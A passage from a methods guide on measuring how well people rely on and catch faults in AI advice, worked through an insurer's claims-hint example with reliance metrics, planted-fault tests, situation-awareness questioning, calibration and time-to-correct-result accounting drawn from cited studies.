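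Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse. In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The physicians corrected 110 of these answers and left 61 uncorrected, a RAIR of 64.3%. In another 48, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. They kept 31 of these answers and gave up 17, an RSR of 64.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so copying it every time would have been more accurate.

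The citations made a large difference to both rates:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The citations were meant to help physicians check the answer, but they may also have made wrong answers more convincing. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss this.

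This interpretation is tentative because Chanda and colleagues did not plant errors or vary the citations. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The RSR figures are also based on only 48 decisions. A test with planted faults could settle the question by attaching either supportive-looking or irrelevant passages to the same wrong answers.

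### Asking first or showing the hint at once

RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction can only be calculated if participants answer once before seeing the hint and again afterwards. Schemmer and colleagues took this two-step procedure from research on how people use advice from other people, and it has since become the usual one. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used it. Four showed the advice from the start, and some of those also used the two-step version.

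Handlers who must answer before they see the hint have to read the claim, whereas at work they might go straight to the hint. Asking for an answer first could therefore make them look more careful than they will be after release. The physicians described by Columbia DBMI deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion first. But the order doesn't always matter. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who saw the AI's assessment along with the question were about as accurate as those who answered first.

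A second answer can also be better because the person has thought about the question twice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this from the effect of CORA. The insurer could add a few claims where handlers get no hint but can still change their answer. If they correct 10% of their mistakes on those claims, the RAIR of 70% overstates the effect of the hints.

Handlers may also rush the first answer because they know help is coming. That would lower the apparent baseline and create more mistakes for the AI to correct. The team can check for this by comparing the accuracy of the first answers with accuracy in the earlier pilot without AI. In the example, both are 70%, so there's no sign of rushing.

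The insurer's feature will show the hint as soon as a handler opens a claim, and the promise covers that situation. The main test should therefore show the hint at once, while a smaller separate group can answer before seeing it to provide RAIR and RSR. For the main group, the net loss of 25 points between unaided decisions and decisions with a faulty hint is a rough substitute for these measures. Such a figure combines changes in both directions. In the 400 decisions, handlers changed 28 right answers to wrong ones after a faulty hint and corrected three wrong ones.

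### Sensitivity and criterion

Handlers can reject more faulty hints either by getting better at telling them from right ones or by becoming more suspicious of all hints. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, has a separate measure for each.

Signal detection theory assumes that every hint leaves the handler with some suspicion. The amount varies from hint to hint, but it is higher on average for faulty hints than for correct ones. The handler rejects a hint when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

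Let *H* be the share of faulty hints rejected (0.45) and *F* the share of right hints rejected (0.10). The function *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, and most spreadsheets can calculate it. Here *z*(0.45) is −0.13 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = −0.13 + 1.28 ≈ 1.16 (before rounding the two values)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½ × (−0.13 − 1.28) ≈ 0.70

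A *d′* of zero means that handlers rejected faulty and right hints equally often. A positive *c* means that they lean towards accepting hints. Some researchers count accepting a right hint as the "hit", which leaves *d′* the same but reverses the sign of *c*, so a report has to include the definition of a hit.

Handlers could have reached a *d′* close to 1.16 without examining the hints. If they had ignored the hints and stuck to their first answers, they would have "rejected" 70% of the faulty hints and 30% of the right ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.05 and a *c* of 0. Seeing the hints therefore raised *d′* only slightly and mainly made handlers more willing to accept them. If only *c* had changed, accuracy would have risen from 70% to about 77.5%, so most of the improvement to 79% came from going along with an AI that was usually right.

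Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with 240 people. Participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The advice was shown from the start. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with explanations. The richer display raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9% because people accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%), even though they rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%).

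These pooled rates give a *d′* of 0.31 with the plain display and 0.38 with the richer one, while *c* rises from 0.31 to 0.56, so the main difference with the richer display was that people agreed with the AI more often. Mishra and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in rejection of wrong advice across their four displays, and nothing in the results suggests that it improved.

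The best value of *c* depends on how common faults are and how serious each kind of error is. If one hint in four is faulty and both errors are equally serious, a handler with a *d′* of 1.16 would be most accurate at a *c* of about 0.95, but less than half a percentage point more accurate than at 0.70. If accepting a faulty hint were five times as serious as rejecting a right one, the best *c* would be about −0.44, and the handlers would be far too trusting.

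Both numbers depend on the assumption that suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of hint, which can't be tested with a single pair of rates. They also become infinite if someone rejects all or none of the hints of one kind, which will happen often with five faulty hints per person. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Pooling all handlers' responses avoids the problem, but if some handlers are trusting and others suspicious, the pooled *d′* will tend to be too low.

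### Accepting too many hints or the wrong ones

People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But if most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong hints, that seems to suggest they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues argue that this contradiction arises because the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't separate how many hints people accept from which ones they accept.

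Their approach compares people with an ideal decision-maker who, for every case, chooses between the person's first answer and the hint. Applied to the 400 claims, it has five steps:

1. Find the baseline, which is the better of always keeping the first answer (280 right) and always taking the hint (300). Here it is 300.
2. Find the benchmark, which is the best score anyone could reach by choosing case by case. At least one of the two was right on all but 30 claims, so a perfect chooser would score 370.
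3. Find the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which handlers went with the AI. This is the switch fraction, 91 out of 160.
4. Find the best score possible at that same reliance level. A perfect chooser forced to accept 91 hints would take all 90 right ones and one faulty one, and would score 369.
5. Compare these with the handlers' actual score, 315.

The distance from baseline to benchmark, 70 claims, is the most that combining the handlers' answers with the hints could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

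reliance loss = (370 − 369) / 70 ≈ 1%

discrimination loss = (369 − 315) / 70 ≈ 77%

The handlers achieved the remaining 21%. They accepted 91 hints, almost exactly the right number (90), but 28 of those were faulty, and they rejected 27 correct ones. Telling them to trust the AI less would probably lead them to accept fewer faulty hints but reject more correct ones. They need help telling the two kinds apart. Lee's "regret" is a simpler version of the same comparison. It subtracts the share of correct final answers (78.75%) from the share of cases in which either the person or the AI was right (92.5%), which gives about 14 percentage points.

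The benchmark of 370 assumes that handlers always know who is right, which no real person does. Guo and colleagues call it an upper bound and suggest a lower benchmark, set by an ideal decision-maker who sees only which group of similar cases a claim belongs to and picks whichever answer is usually better in that group. Suppose all 160 disagreements formed one group. The hint is right in 90 of them, so the best policy would be to accept it every time, and handlers who accept it 57% of the time would be under-relying. Whether people rely too much therefore depends on what they could have known. Schemmer and colleagues make the related point that if an AI's errors follow no pattern that anyone could detect, people should follow whichever is better on average, the AI or themselves.

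Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyse earlier experiments and reached a different diagnosis. In one experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did accept too many recommendations, but that this lowered their performance very little and most of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones.

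In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than they were that even someone who chose perfectly when to rely on it would hardly have beaten it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together. The insurer can avoid this problem by comparing its pilot answers with the AI's before the main test, because if the benchmark is barely above the baseline, even excellent handlers can't show much improvement.

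The approach can also weight errors differently, so a wrongly refused claim could count more than a wrongly paid one. But it needs first answers, and it treats each decision as a choice between two fixed options.

### How far studies disagree

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* shows little agreement on these measures among the 22 studies it reviews, all of which set out to measure appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported RAIR, nine RSR, eight the agreement rate and eight the switch fraction. Five reported accuracy on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For the insurer, that accuracy would be 105 out of 160, or 66%.

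The studies also follow three views of what to count. Ten count only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues. The other two assess whether the technology dominated the person's judgement, for better or worse. Suppose a handler is wrong, sees a right hint and accepts it. This is "appropriate reliance" on the first view, "correct AI reliance" on the second and "beneficial over-reliance" on the third. A reader who doesn't know how the last term is defined could easily mistake this success for a failure.

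Even the same word can refer to different formulas. Here are four ways to express over-reliance or something close to it, all from the 400 decisions:

| What the team counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hints accepted | All faulty hints | 55 / 100 = 55% |
| Right first answers given up for a faulty hint (1 − RSR) | Right first answers that met a faulty hint | 28 / 70 = 40% |
| Right first answers given up for a faulty hint | All first answers that differed from the hint | 28 / 160 = 17.5% |
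| Right first answers changed to wrong ones | All decisions | 31 / 400 = 8% |

The third figure uses the definition of over-reliance in the review's appendix, and the fourth uses Lee's "changed-to-wrong". The first two figures are above the insurer's limit of 35% and the last two are below it. The promise was about wrong decisions on claims with a faulty hint, so only the first figure can be used to test it. The team should write the whole formula into its plan, including the denominator, and publish the counts so that others can calculate the other figures.

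### Drafts, code and agents

All the measures so far depend on a person accepting or rejecting a single answer. If the insurer's feature drafted a letter to the customer, a handler might rewrite the opening, keep a sound paragraph and overlook a wrong date, neither accepting nor rejecting the draft as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues also count it as over-reliance when someone gives an AI a task they should not have delegated, which a record of accepted outputs may miss entirely.

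If the team planted the wrong date, it can score that fault separately by checking whether it is still in the letter the handler sends. The over-reliance rate is then the share of planted faults left in the sent letters. The harmless edits no longer affect the rate, but the team also has to check whether handlers removed correct details.

When the AI works through several steps, the team can measure reliance on each one. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims that contained several facts, such as a trade agreement's type, purpose and signatories. Some participants went through the same steps as the AI, with its answer and source documents for each, so the researchers could see where they relied on it. Working through the steps did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the AI's final advice was misleading. Asking people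 to also judge how useful each document was made their results worse, probably because it took too much effort.

For a motor claim, the steps might be checking whether the policy was in force, whether it covered the driver and whether the accident caused the damage. Recording each step separately could show that handlers catch wrong dates but accept whatever the AI concludes about drivers. An error in the first step can make all later steps wrong, so the team must avoid counting one mistake several times. If the real product shows only a final verdict, making handlers go through the steps tests a different product.

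Work with a coding assistant or an agent may involve hundreds of steps and no fixed order. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, therefore measure how much of the work a person leaves to the AI. Software records the person's screen, clicks and keystrokes and divides the session into steps. A language model identifies the steps that involved AI and replaces each with the steps an average person would have needed without it. If the real session had *n* steps and the imagined one without AI has *m*, then:

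Offloading Score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

A session of 120 steps that would have taken 200 without AI scores 80 / 200, or 0.40.

The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who built web applications with AI tools of their choice in either one hour or four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from the AI was also higher in the one-hour group, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.072), and the developers' own ratings of mental effort hardly differed. Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four.

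The imagined session is the weak point because it describes an average person, although human raters found more than 85% of a sample of its steps plausible. An expert who would have needed only 130 steps gets the same score as a beginner who would have needed 300.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried to find the level at which reliance becomes excessive. They asked the developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. The correlation between the reliance score and understanding was −0.145, which is compatible with no relationship in a sample of 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 11 people who had relied heavily on the AI and still understood their programs well. Five of the 11 had used it for features they did not know how to build, so they may have been learning from it. But leaving out people who don't fit the trend will almost always strengthen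 a correlation, so the threshold the researchers derived from the remaining developers needs to be tested again.

The Offloading Score also doesn't depend on whether the AI's work was right. A developer who hands over a task and receives perfect code can score the same as one who receives code with a security hole. To measure over-reliance in such work, a team can plant a silent fault in one of the agent's steps and record whether the person opens that step's output, whether they correct the fault, and whether it remains at the end. The team can then use the score to check whether the people who missed the fault were those who had left most of the work to the agent, which the fault's survival rate alone cannot show.

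## Measuring awareness

A handler who rejects a faulty hint has not necessarily seen what is wrong with it. In the insurer's 400 decisions, handlers rejected 45 of the 100 faulty hints, but also 30 of the 300 right ones. Suppose they reject 10% of the hints in which they have found no fault, whether those hints are right or not. If *p* is the share of faulty hints they recognise as faulty, then:

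0.45 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.10

This makes *p* about 0.39, so handlers would have recognised 39 of the faulty hints and rejected another six by luck. Even 39 may be too high, because a handler who never reads the hint but judges the claim correctly also rejects the hint, without knowing that it contained a wrong date.

A person may sense that something is wrong but fail to find it, or find it but fail to fix it. Reliance figures include both cases as misses, along with people who never looked, although each case needs a different remedy.

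### Noticing, locating, explaining and correcting

The insurer can score these steps separately. In claim A07, the faulty hint gives 1 March as the start of cover, but the policy gives 5 March, and the accident happened on 3 March.

| Step | What the handler does | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Marks the hint as doubtful | Share of faulty hints marked, next to the share of right hints marked |
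| Locating | Points to the start date | Right if the handler selects the sentence with the planted fault |
| Explaining | Says that the policy gives 5 March, so the accident came before cover began | Two raters compare the answer with a key written before the test |
| Correcting | Refuses the claim and records the right date | Right if no trace of the fault remains in the finished work |

Asking handlers after every claim whether the hint was sound will soon make them look for faults, which they might not do at work. The insurer could instead save these questions for two extra claims at the end of the session, one with a right hint and one with a faulty one, and ask them only after the handler has made a final decision. If the released feature will have a button for reporting a bad hint, the test version should have it too, and every use of it counts as noticing.

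### Where programmers lost the fault

Dissanayake and colleagues traced such steps in their coding study. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a silent fault and one with a visible fault. Participants' work had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Solutions with a silent fault passed the checks, while those with a visible fault failed and a comment explained the problem.

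The researchers had usable results for 71 silent faults, of which participants corrected 28 (39%). From the participants' messages to the agent, the test code they ran and their edits, the researchers worked out how far each attempt got:

| Step reached | Silent faults (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
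| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected the other two without a targeted test.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total was not zero.

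The 43 misses therefore had several causes. In six, participants relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, they did more, but only in a general way. In five they tested for a different problem, in five they misread output that revealed the fault, and in four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. A reminder to check would have been relevant mainly to the six, since in nearly all the other cases people were already checking. The counts for the middle steps may be off by a few because they rest on judgement. A second researcher coded a sample of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it.

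Participants corrected 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They made an extra check in about the same share of attempts in both rounds (92% and 91%), but recognised the fault in 54% of cases in the second round, up from 31%. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them the results of their first three solutions. One participant, surprised by a failure, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Practice may also have helped, and its effect can't be separated from that of the feedback without a group that got no feedback. The first-round figure of 28% is more relevant for a team that wants to know how unsuspecting users behave.

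The study's finding that people catch more silent faults straight after a visible one (12 of 24) than when a correct solution comes in between (one of 11) needs even more caution, because those 11 cases come from six people. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If one of the six had caught one more fault, the *p*-value from Fisher's exact test comparing the two rates would have risen from about 0.02 to about 0.14. Across all task orders, participants caught 39% of the silent faults that came before the visible one and 40% of those that came after it.

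### Logs of checking

Logs take almost no effort to collect and don't disturb the participant, but a tester can easily read too much into them. Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault. Time is also a weak measure of awareness when tasks differ. Participants spent 6.1 minutes on the task with the refund fault, which they caught most often, and 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times, where they caught the fault least often.

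The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish catches from misses either, but the share of time without any typing did. It was 62% for catches and 43% for misses, perhaps because people who stopped typing were reading the code. A monitoring tool that treated an idle keyboard as inattention would have rated people as less attentive in the catches than in the misses.

A more useful entry in the insurer's log is whether the handler opened the document that contradicts the hint. The fault sheet already lists this document for every claim, and for A07 it is the first page of the policy. A handler who refuses the claim without opening that page may be right, but can't have confirmed the date. One who opens it and still approves the claim has missed the fault or has not read closely. This measure works only if handlers must click to see the evidence, because a log cannot record what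 someone reads on a page that is already open.

### Gaze and physiology

Eye tracking can partly fill that gap. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 people with clinical training, from medical students to attending physicians, whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lung. An AI recommendation appeared beside every image, and six of the 24 recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could open a card that listed the region to inspect and the signs to look for but gave no second verdict. All participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

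When the recommendation was wrong, people with the card moved their gaze between the recommendation and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for people without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.12 seconds against 4.26). But they rejected only 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for people without it. The difference is about nine rejections in 168 cases, which could easily be chance, and Han and colleagues do not present it as an improvement in diagnosis.

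The same study shows how much a click log can miss. The software recorded when participants zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card. The published percentages imply that participants rejected about a third of the wrong recommendations without taking any of these actions, presumably because they could already see the X-ray.

Participants also looked back and forth more when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. The same six images had the wrong recommendation for everyone, so the extra looking could reflect either suspicion or images that were harder to read. Rotating the faults among the cases, as the insurer does, would have distinguished between these explanations.

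In the coding study, gaze did not reliably indicate who caught a fault. Across all silent-fault tasks, people's eyes came to rest less often when they caught the fault (147 times a minute) than when they missed it (167). This difference was reversed among the 16 people who caught one silent fault and missed the other, so the overall figure probably reflected differences between people more than how carefully they were checking. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish between types of task or between catches and misses. They mostly showed participants calming down as the session went on. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

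These null results are consistent with other research. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews of ways to measure awareness. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with direct questions about the situation, four found a significant correlation. Heart measures also respond to workload. Three studies found that brain activity correlated with awareness, but that is a small number, and few product teams could fit every participant with electrodes.

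Eye tracking also has practical drawbacks that affect the result. Testers have to calibrate the equipment for each person, and Han and colleagues lost the gaze data for 59 of 1,343 cases. Dissanayake and colleagues could recruit only people who could work without their prescription glasses. At the insurer, the same rule might exclude many of the longest-serving handlers. Gaze is worth recording when the team has a specific question about the screen, such as whether anyone reads the line showing when cover starts.

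### Confidence and calibration

Asking people how sure they are takes a few seconds. Calibration is the match between how sure they are and how often they are right, and testers can measure it if handlers give the probability, in per cent, that their decision is correct:

calibration gap = average confidence − share of decisions that are right

A handler who is 90% sure of each of ten decisions and gets seven right has a gap of 20 points between confidence and accuracy. One who is 70% sure each time and also gets seven right has no gap, but can't tell which three are wrong. The Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², captures both problems. The outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The first handler scores 0.25 and the second 0.21. A third, who is 90% sure of the seven right decisions and 60% sure of the three wrong ones,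 scores about 0.12.

For oversight, the third handler's ability matters most, because someone who feels less sure about a bad decision can ask a colleague. Participants in the coding study showed little of this ability. They missed 43 silent faults, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for faults they had corrected and 4.12 for faults they had missed. Average confidence hardly changed in the second round, although they had seen their results by then.

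Handlers also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were somewhat more informative. The 16 handlers who caught one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it. But handlers who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others, so a rating is informative only when compared with the same handler's other ratings.

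Faulty advice can create a very large calibration gap. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model that the researchers had chosen because it was almost always wrong on these questions. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%. People without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, and people with it declined 1% to 6%. The drop was just as sharp in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

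Only one of the five experiments measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 29.6 | 28% | about 2 points |
| With AI | 75.9 | 10% | about 66 points |

When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, those with access to AI consulted it a little less and got 17% of answers right, but their confidence was still 73.5.

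The experiment shows that a wrong answer from an AI can make people feel sure about something they would otherwise have admitted not knowing. It does not show that this is always foolish. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the model could not be sensible delegation, because the model was usually wrong, but the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. Three newer models were often right on all but the hardest of the same questions, so someone used to such models had some reason to believe the answer. The fault rate was also close to 100%, far higher than in any feature a company would release. No one has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

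When the AI helps, calibration can improve. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices working on biology problems were overconfident both with and without a language model, but less so with one. When they claimed to be 100% sure, those with a model scored about 45%, against 35% for those without. The insurer should therefore calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy separately for right and faulty hints. An average over both could look excellent even if handlers were as confident in the cases where they missed a fault as in all the others.

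Asking about confidence may also change what people do. In the film experiment with confidence ratings, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions. In the next experiment, which had no ratings, they declined 32%. The researchers suspect that having to rate an answer encourages people to give one. If handlers can normally refer difficult claims to a senior colleague, the insurer should keep that option in the test and count referrals, which show doubt without an extra question. It can then ask a separate group for confidence ratings, or ask for them only on the last few claims.

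### Stopping the task to ask questions

Human-factors researchers usually call this subject situation awareness. Following the engineer Mica Endsley, they commonly divide it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Her Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three. The tester freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays, asks questions about the situation and compares the answers with the facts.

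According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, good questions are clear, concern only what matters for the task, and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. The paper also recommends asking them at random moments instead of saving them all for the end. Researchers decide what matters by listing the goals of the job and the facts a person needs for each. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* used this method to study intensive care teams, who answered 12 to 14 questions at a time.

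For the claims feature, a set of questions on claim A07 could look like this:

| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What did the feature recommend? | Approving the claim |
| Perception | On what date did cover begin? | 5 March |
| Comprehension | Was the policy in force on the day of the accident? | No |
| Comprehension | Which would change the verdict: a different start date, a different repairer or a different car colour? | A different start date |
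| Projection | The customer reports a second accident, on 6 March. Will the start date rule it out? | No |

The second question tests memory and also shows whether the handler took the date from the hint, which gives 1 March, or read the policy, which gives 5 March.

Such a question can also reveal the fault. The insurer should therefore choose claims at random, freeze the screen just after the handler submits a decision, and ask about correct hints as often as faulty ones. Handlers may still read start dates more carefully afterwards, so the questions should vary from claim to claim, and the insurer should measure the miss rate in a separate group that isn't asked them. When someone supervises an agent through a long task, it makes more sense to freeze the work in the middle, because the aim is then to measure awareness of its current state.

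Freezing a task to ask questions takes time. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants in a flight simulator answered 38 questions in six freezes of up to five minutes each, which could add half an hour to a session. They had to turn away from the displays while answering. The method can be simpler in office work. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military exercise in which a quiz popped up on the staff's monitors twice a day. The quiz writers had to know in advance what would be happening at those times, but this is not a problem in a test where the team has prepared every claim.

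The evidence for SAGAT is better than the evidence for other measures of awareness. Moens and colleagues report that it detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These percentages may be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no difference. Self-ratings of awareness mostly did not correlate with answers to SAGAT questions, and seem to reflect confidence and workload instead.

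A high score still does not prove that someone would catch a fault. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, according to its 2026 summary. The score also depends on what testers ask. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people search a map together with an AI-controlled aircraft. The researchers paused the game every minute to ask about matters such as the position and condition of both aircraft, for a total of 48 questions per person. Participants who had read a description of the AI or practised with it used it differently from the rest, but awareness scores were similar in all groups. To test whether participants knew how the AI decides, rather than where it is, the researchers used a separate quiz on what it would do in three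 given situations. The insurer could likewise ask handlers whether the feature takes later amendments to a policy into account.

### Asking while the work goes on

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the screen stays on during the task while the tester asks one question at a time and records both the answer and how long it takes. People may look things up, which suits office work, where nobody needs to memorise a date they can find in the file. At the insurer, the question could arrive as a chat message from a colleague, such as "Was this driver on the policy in June?" A handler who already knows will answer quickly, while one who relied on the hint will have to search or will repeat the hint.

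With SPAM, a slow answer may only mean that the handler was busy. People can also postpone a question until a quieter moment, which makes them look more aware than they were. SPAM detected expected differences 64% of the time, less often than SAGAT. It may also be more disruptive, although it doesn't stop the work. Moens and colleagues cite 15 studies of SPAM, six of which found that it harmed performance or raised workload, and 11 studies of SAGAT, none of which found such an effect. Other reviews consider SAGAT's freezes more intrusive, so a team should compare a few sessions with and without questions before choosing either method.

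### Which measures can stand alone

A measure can stand alone if a good result on it would be hard to get without the thing the team wants to know about. By that standard, most of the instruments can only support others:

| Measure | Main cost or disturbance | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Faults corrected, reported with right hints rejected | Making the faults | Alone, for whether people catch such faults |
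| Faults located and explained | Raters' time; alerts people to later faults | Alone, for whether they recognised the fault |
| Questions during a freeze | Writing the questions; interrupts the work | Alone, but only for knowledge of the situation |
| Questions without a freeze | Extra workload | Support |
| Log of checking | Almost none | Support, to find where attempts failed |
| Confidence | May discourage people from admitting doubt | Support, to see whether people know when to ask for help |
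| Gaze | Equipment, calibration, excluded participants | Support, for specific questions about the screen |
| Heart rate and breathing | Equipment; also reflect workload and settling in | Not worth collecting for this purpose |

Whether the insurer's promise holds depends on the share of faulty hints that handlers correct. The log and the two extra claims at the end help explain the result. If most handlers who miss the fault never opened the policy, the team might put the relevant page next to the hint. If they opened it but overlooked the date, moving the page will do little, and highlighting the date might work better. High confidence or long working times should not be grounds for releasing a feature whose faults get through, because people in the coding study who missed a fault had usually checked something and felt sure of the result.

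## Measuring productivity and the cost of checking

A handler who accepts the faulty hint on claim A07 may finish in four minutes. One who notices the wrong date has to work out the verdict without the hint and may need eleven. Measured by time alone, the first handler is almost three times as productive, but somebody will later spend an hour reopening the claim, recovering the payment and writing to the customer. In the coding study, participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the silent fault as on those where they missed it. Average time per task is a fair measure of productivity only if the quality of the work is the same in every condition, which is almost never true in a test with planted faults.

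### Time to a correct result

A better measure is the time people spend until the result is right, including checking, correction and any rework after they thought they had finished:

time to a correct result = time to the first finished answer + share of answers that are wrong × time to put one right

For the claims feature, suppose that a handler needs six minutes for a claim without a hint and four with one, including any checking. Rejecting a hint takes another seven minutes, because the handler then has to work out the answer alone. Putting a wrong decision right takes 60 minutes. With the accuracy figures from earlier sections, the average minutes per claim are:

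| | Unaided | Right hint | Faulty hint | Hints at the natural fault rate (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, checking and deciding | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Working out another answer after rejecting the hint | – | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Later rework | 18 | 6 | 33 | 8.7 |
| **Time to a correct result** | **24** | **10.7** | **40.2** | **13.6** |

If the team timed the work only up to the first decision, the feature would seem to save about 18% of the handlers' time (4.9 minutes against 6). With rework included, it saves 43%, because handlers make fewer mistakes with it. Including rework can also turn an apparent saving into a loss. If a feature saved five minutes on every letter but caused an error that took an hour to fix in one letter in ten, it would add an average of one minute per letter.

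### Logging the parts

The claims program can record when a handler opens a claim, sees the hint, opens each document, changes an answer and submits the decision. Time spent in the document that the fault sheet lists as evidence is a rough measure of checking. Correction time is the time between rejecting the hint and submitting another answer.

Rework is harder to measure because the test ends before any customer can complain. The team can time other handlers as they correct a random sample of the wrong decisions. It can also look up how long the department spent on claims it reopened last year.

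When the work leaves few clicks to log, testers can use screen recordings. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand at a resolution of about ten seconds. Their categories included writing code, testing it, searching for information, prompting the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They then discarded recordings with problems, such as a length that differed by more than 20% from the time the developer had reported, which left 84 hours. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

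The log should have a separate category for waiting, because someone who gives an agent a 20-minute job may answer email in the meantime. It should record both the time the person worked on the task and the total time until the task was finished.

The team also needs a rule for abandoned tasks, because dropping them from the analysis makes whichever condition leads people to give up more often look better than it is. Suppose a handler finishes eight claims in five minutes each and gives up on two others after 20 minutes each. The finished claims average five minutes, but the handler spent 80 minutes in total, or ten minutes per finished claim. The team should keep every claim in the condition it was assigned to, count the time spent on it and report how many claims people abandoned. If handlers at this insurer normally pass such claims to a senior colleague, the team should also count the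 colleague's time.

### Workload

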